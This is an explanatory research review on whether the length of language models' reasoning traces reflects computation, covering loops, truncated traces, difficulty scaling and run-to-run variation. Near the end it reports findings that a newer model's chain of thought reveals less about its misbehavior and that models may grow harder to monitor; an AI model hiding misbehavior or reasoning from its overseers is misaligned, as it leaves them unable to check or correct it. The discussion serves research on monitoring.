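Coding tasks make it easy to compare the length of a model's reasoning with the length of its solution. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Qwen3-32B had to write a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. The model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before giving a correct solution of 103 tokens. It used 2,923 of the reasoning tokens to revise code, 1,541 to draft it, 1,496 to choose a method, 1,175 to understand the task, 84 to write out the solution within the trace and the remaining 211 to check it.

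In this trace, almost all the reasoning came before the finished solution, so stopping the model as soon as it had one would have saved only 3% of the tokens. The trace is also more than twice as long as the model's median for this set of problems, which was 3,318 tokens.

The purpose of the tokens depends on the task. Huang and colleagues labeled segments of 104 traces by hand. Checking made up 34.3% of segments in code generation but only 4.8% in bug fixing, where locating the fault made up the largest share, 46.1%. The same percentage increase in length could therefore mean more checking in code generation and a longer search for the fault in bug fixing. These shares are approximate, since the two main annotators initially agreed on only 68.6% of segments.

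Much of this reasoning seems dispensable. The researchers deleted the second half of each trace and had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write the solution from what remained. For all four models that had produced the traces, these solutions were not significantly less accurate than solutions written from the full trace. But on the two code-generation benchmarks, accuracy was lower in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.1 percentage points, which suggests a small real loss.

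### Traces that never finish

Some reasoning traces reach the token limit before the model returns any code. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) call this overflow in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, where they tested seven open-weight models with about 32,000 tokens per task. Overflow was generally rare on simple functions, although OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. On harder benchmarks, several models overflowed more than half the time.

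Of the overflowed traces, 94% ended in a loop, in which the model repeated the same passage at least three times over 2,000 characters or more. Length alone isn't enough to identify a loop, because 99% of the traces that used more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer contained none.

Twist and colleagues probably made loops more common by having the models always choose the most likely next token. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that models often loop at this setting and at low temperatures generally. Larger models looped less, and models trained on another model's traces looped much more than the model they had learned from. They also showed that loops can arise when a step that makes progress is hard to learn and a circular step is easy, because the model then gives the circular step too much probability.

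An error could set off such a loop by leaving a model stuck. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the open and closed reasoning models it tested, usually starting when the reasoning got stuck. Loops could therefore account for some of the large average increases in the main experiment, where five of the nine models were trained on another model's traces.

Even without looping, a model can use up many tokens after one wrong turn, though every later step looks sensible. In the truncated ARBOR traces, 56% of tokens went to otherwise ordinary work on branches that could no longer succeed, while only 7.5% went to repetition and other marked failures. Li and colleagues examined 441 truncated traces for problems that the model had finished in another attempt, and found that giving back all the tokens spent on marked failures would have let only 2% of those traces finish.

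Forcing a model to stop reasoning and answer can save many tokens. When Twist and colleagues did this to Llama-R1-8B at the best limit they found, its average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900, and its tokens per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. The figures per correct answer overstate typical token use. At 15,000 tokens per attempt and about 29% accuracy, a correct answer should take about 52,000 tokens. The 300,000 figure is higher because it averages six ratios, one per benchmark setting, and the settings where the model almost never succeeds dominate the average. The researchers also chose the best limit after seeing the results.

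### How to report unfinished traces

A token limit caps the measured length change, so the measurement understates the largest increases. The size of the understatement depends on the limit and on how the researcher treats truncated traces. Suppose a model normally uses 4,000 tokens. After an error, it recovers within 4,400 tokens in 90% of runs and loops indefinitely in the other 10%. The table shows the length change the researcher would report.

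| Treatment of truncated traces | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | +10% | +10% |
| Count them at the limit | +19% | +79% |

Leaving out truncated traces can make sense for some purposes, as when *SEER* (2025) estimated how much of a finished trace was useful. But when measuring the harm an error does, leaving them out removes the runs in which the error may have done the most damage, and it inflates measured accuracy. On grade-school problems with a limit of 512 tokens, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that 99.0% of finished traces were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones, even after attempts to extract an answer from the incomplete text.

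*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) proposes a better method, which is to keep every run and label it right, wrong or unfinished. A run that stops at 8,000 tokens counts as unfinished, with a length of at least 8,000 tokens, rather than as a wrong answer of exactly that length. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. Researchers can then report the share of runs with each outcome at each number of tokens, separately for edited and control runs. If 2% of control runs and 12% of edited runs are unfinished at the same limit, the error has an effect that the lengths of the finished runs don't show.

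The median length stays valid as long as fewer than half of the runs are unfinished. The true mean can't be calculated, because it depends on how long the unfinished runs would have been, but the mean of the recorded lengths still shows what a provider pays under the token limit.

Averages also describe some models poorly. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, Nemotron-4B either finished in under 2,000 tokens, with 88% of answers correct, or used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% correct. In such a model, an error might mainly move runs from the short group to the long one, so the share of runs in each group is more informative than a percentage change in average length.

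Raising the token limit lets more traces finish, but it does not always let all of them finish. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a model trained on another model's traces ran out of tokens on 58% of 50 competition problems with a limit of 600 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, 22% of its traces were still unfinished, so their full lengths are unknown.

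## Whether token counts measure computation

Within one model, a higher token count means more computation, since each extra token takes roughly the same amount of calculation. It doesn't by itself show that the problem, or the error in it, required more reasoning, because a model can write more about an easy problem than a hard one.

### Longer traces for larger problems

The clearest support for the claim about difficulty comes from tasks whose size an experimenter can set. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five R1-Distill models four simple tasks: adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and finding the number at a given position in a list. The problems had between 2 and 500 items, with 100 problems at each size. Among correct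 answers, the average output length followed a power law:

average length = A × (n / n₀)^α

Here n is the number of items, n₀ is a fixed reference size, A is the output length at that size, and α determines how fast the output length grows. On the list task, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the output 43 to 48% longer.

The list task also shows a limit of this evidence. A program can look up the 300th item in one step, however long the list is. The models presumably copy or count through part of the list, so their output length depends on their method as well as on what the problem requires.

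The averages also leave out wrong answers, which became common as problems grew. On addition, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially, with a decay scale of about 26 numbers for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model. For large problems, a small model's average length therefore comes from the few it still solved, which may have been the easier ones.

Larger models solved larger problems but didn't use fewer tokens. On the list task, individual models differed from the overall trend by a factor of about 1.5, in no consistent direction.

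Harder questions also lead to longer traces on ordinary benchmarks. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, the average number of tokens grew roughly exponentially with a question's estimated difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found more thinking on harder questions, but among attempts at the same question, shorter ones were preferable. Average length can therefore reflect difficulty even if the longest attempt at a question did no more useful work than the shortest.

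### Human response times

If length reflects difficulty, traces should be longer on problems that take people longer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. On seven kinds of task, the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces had an average correlation with human response times of 0.57 within a task and 0.97 across tasks, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). MIT News reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming colored grids took the most.

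The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven averages. Within a task, a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. But other tasks show a similar relationship. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found it in three frontier models, and Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found it in problems that require finding the most likely explanation.

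In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that the correlation doesn't show that the tokens help the model solve the tasks. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, and that the model reproduces this pattern.

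Hu and Wang tested arithmetic more systematically, with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared easier and harder versions of problems, such as sums with and without carrying, or sums of two and three numbers. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. This answers only part of the objection, because it shows that the models don't write a standard amount for every sum, but they might still have learned to write more for harder sums from longer demonstrations.

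Hu and Wang's other main result is weaker. The correlation with human times stayed the same at low, medium and high effort, which they interpret as a sign of stability. But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially on arithmetic. As they acknowledge in describing their method, an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the trace lengths didn't change either.

The type of training seems to matter more. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study in which models that learned by imitating finished traces had an average correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Five of the nine models in the main experiment learned by imitation, so their token counts may be a particularly poor guide to difficulty.

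All these studies compare whole problems, so they don't test whether an error that takes a person longer to repair also takes a model more tokens.

### Shorter traces on the hardest puzzles

Chains of thought can also get shorter as problems get harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

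As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more. Close to the point where accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trace of a given length could therefore come from a puzzle the model solved comfortably or from one far beyond its ability.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that these results show a limit on reasoning. It argues that the models took their output limits into account, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

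In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle in which actors and their agents share a boat. They reply that the failures began long before any output limit could matter. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. Most models also failed at the river crossing with three actor-agent pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

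This answer explains accuracy well but length less completely. A model might still reason less because a full list of moves would be very long, even if the mistakes in its list have another cause. The two sides largely agree about the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this difference to river crossings of that size being rarer in its training data.

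Newer models differ widely in how the length of their reasoning changes as problems get harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested them on logical deductions that required increasingly deep proofs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth, and their token counts grew only modestly. Qwen3.6-27B wrote most at depths of 8 to 10, then fell to about 40,000 tokens, half its limit. Kimi K2.6 wrote most at a depth of about 16. Qwen3.5 kept writing more as the proofs got deeper, without necessarily making better deductions. An error that makes a problem harder could therefore lengthen Qwen3.5's trace, barely affect GPT-5.5's and shorten Kimi K2.6's.

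### Unfamiliar text and opening words

Chain-of-thought length may depend on how familiar a problem is rather than how hard it is. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of steps A* takes measures exactly how much work each maze requires. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the models' traces was only loosely related to this number. Where the two matched, the mazes tended to be close to the training examples.

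These were not general reasoning models, so the result may not carry over. If it does, it could help explain why Wikipedia text lengthened traces so much in the main experiment. A paragraph about slavery in the middle of a mathematics solution is unlike almost anything a model would have seen there during training, even though it poses no difficult problem.

Even a trace's first word affects its length. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), traces on grade-school mathematics problems were substantially longer when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when they began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start its trace for every question with each of the four words in turn, so question difficulty can't explain it. An edit that changes a trace's wording, such as paraphrasing, might therefore change its length without changing how much reasoning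 the problem requires.

### Writing after the answer has settled

Some of the tokens in a trace come after the model has found its answer. Shojaee and colleagues used a program to check every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its traces. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, later solutions were no more accurate than earlier ones, and often less accurate. With five to seven disks, accuracy improved slightly as the trace went on. The instructions may have lengthened the traces, since they required the model to write out every move of each solution it considered.

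Lee and colleagues found similar behavior when they asked models for provisional answers while the models were reasoning. The behavior can also be hard to prevent. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or disregard a correct answer they have been given.

Provisional answers could show how much of a length change comes from repair. Suppose a model normally settles on its answer after 1,200 tokens and stops at 3,000. After an error, it settles after 1,400 and stops at 3,600. The trace is 20% longer, but the model needed only 200 of the 600 extra tokens to reach a stable answer and wrote the other 400 afterwards.

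*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes counting only what it calls deep-thinking tokens. A model calculates each token in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate after each layer which token the model would produce. A token is deep-thinking if this prediction keeps changing until the later layers instead of settling in the early ones.

deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens

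In one example, the answer to a problem is 13. After the model first writes "13", the prediction for later occurrences settles in progressively earlier layers, so repeating the answer counts as less effort than finding it.

Counting deep-thinking tokens could give a very different result from counting all tokens when an error is inserted. For example, a 3,000-token trace with 20% deep-thinking tokens has 600 of them. If an error lengthens the trace to 4,000 tokens and the ratio falls to 16%, it has 640. The trace is 33% longer but has only 7% more deep-thinking tokens, so most of the added text was probably routine.

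The measure is uncertain because a change in the prediction in a late layer could reflect a choice between two wordings rather than a step in the reasoning. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out closed models. Token counts are still needed to measure total computation, because the model runs every layer for every token, even if the prediction settles early.

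### Variation between runs

A model can use very different numbers of reasoning tokens when it answers the same question twice. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran three closed models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and the largest ratio was 9.7.

The table shows how much this varied by model. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last two columns are calculated from it with a standard formula (5% significance, 80% power):

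runs with the error = runs without it = 15.7 × (coefficient of variation / difference to detect)²

| Model | Coefficient of variation | Largest ratio of longest to shortest run | Runs of each kind needed to detect a 10% difference | Smallest difference that eight runs of each kind can detect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.38 | 9.7 | 227 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 91 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 2.0 | 27 | 18 |

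In the main experiment, a wrong step typically added about 9% more length than a correct one. If the open-weight models in that experiment vary as much as these three, eight continuations are far too few to measure that effect on a single problem. They may vary somewhat less, because the text before the cut stays the same.

The runs can be spread across different problems. If an error adds the same percentage to every problem, 91 problems with one run of each kind are about as informative as one problem with 91 of each. The effect probably differs between problems, so a study needs more runs than the table shows, and adding problems is usually better than repeating the same ones. The main experiment had over a thousand problems, so its averages are fairly precise in this respect, but its results for individual problems are not.

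Chen and colleagues made the repeated runs on different days from the original ones, so some of the variation could come from changes in the providers' systems. Researchers who test closed models should therefore alternate edited and control runs instead of finishing all of one kind first.

### Variation between models

Differences between models are larger. Chen and colleagues report that one model may use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another on the same question. Their printed example asks for the probability that all four of a lottery player's numbers, picked from 1 to 10, match the draw, given that at least two do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used similar methods and both got the right answer, but GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749, about 25 times as many. The amount of reasoning the problem requires can't explain this difference.

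Such gaps make percentage changes hard to compare across models. If each of these models wrote 300 extra tokens to repair an error, GPT-5.2's trace would grow by 65% and Gemini 3 Flash's by less than 3%, so GPT-5.2 would look much less robust. Comparing only the added tokens can instead make a wordier model look less robust, because it may need more tokens to say the same thing. A report should therefore give both figures, along with the length of the control runs.

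### Effort settings and training

Some of the difference between models comes from the settings researchers choose. Chen and colleagues set GPT-5.2 to high effort and GPT-5 Mini to medium, and left the Gemini models' built-in reasoning on, so their figures compare models running at different settings.

The effect of an effort setting depends on the task. Changing the setting made almost no difference to GPT-OSS on short arithmetic problems. But in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how the presentation of options affects agents' choices, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's Astra cost a median of 5.3 times as much at maximum effort as at medium on the same task, and scored no higher. That figure includes the cost of the text the agent read as well as the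 text it wrote.

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that when the reasoning setting is omitted, Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort and can still reason when it chooses to. If a provider changed such a default between two experiments, the model could appear to have become more or less robust to errors.

The effort setting may also interact with the text a researcher adds. In the study of nudges, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default option as without one, at the same effort setting. The researchers suggest the model may have used the extra reasoning to evaluate the default. To test whether an error has a stable effect, a researcher would have to insert it at several effort settings, each with its own control runs.

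Training also changes length, as it did when Yi and colleagues rewarded models for short correct answers. A model trained this way might write less after an error because it writes less about everything, so adding fewer tokens wouldn't by itself show that it had become better at repairing errors.

### Reasoning that is not written down

Token counts also miss any reasoning that a model does in the calculations behind each token without writing it out. They do include the hidden reasoning that providers charge for.

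Vankov and colleagues' experiment shows that models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate on most of the tasks without a reasoning trace as with one. Those tasks were fairly easy, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out on hard ones.

Some evidence suggests that traces are becoming less complete in newer models. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. This evidence is indirect, because a model could leave out a sign of misbehavior and still write out every step of a calculation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* raises the concern that changes in training and continued scaling could make reasoning traces less useful for monitoring.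 *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines the wider possibility that AI systems will become harder to monitor and investigate.

A short recovery in a newer model is therefore ambiguous. Suppose an older model writes 600 extra tokens after a false statement and a newer one writes 40, and both answer correctly. The newer model may have identified the error and corrected it in two sentences. It may also have rejected the statement without writing about it and used the 40 tokens for something else. Or it may have worked out the answer before the error appeared and had nothing to repair.

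With an open-weight model, researchers could partly separate these possibilities by forcing an immediate answer at the same point in the reasoning, with and without the inserted false statement. If 60% of these answers are correct without the statement and 59% with it, the model can disregard the error without writing anything. If accuracy falls to 20% with the statement but the full continuations still succeed, the written reasoning probably contributes to the repair. High accuracy in both conditions would suggest that the model had the answer before the error.

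The claim about expense still holds, because a repair that adds no tokens adds almost no computation, and users pay nothing extra for it. But they lose the means to check the repair. If a model rejects a false statement without comment, its trace may look the same at that point as the trace of a model that never detected the falsehood.
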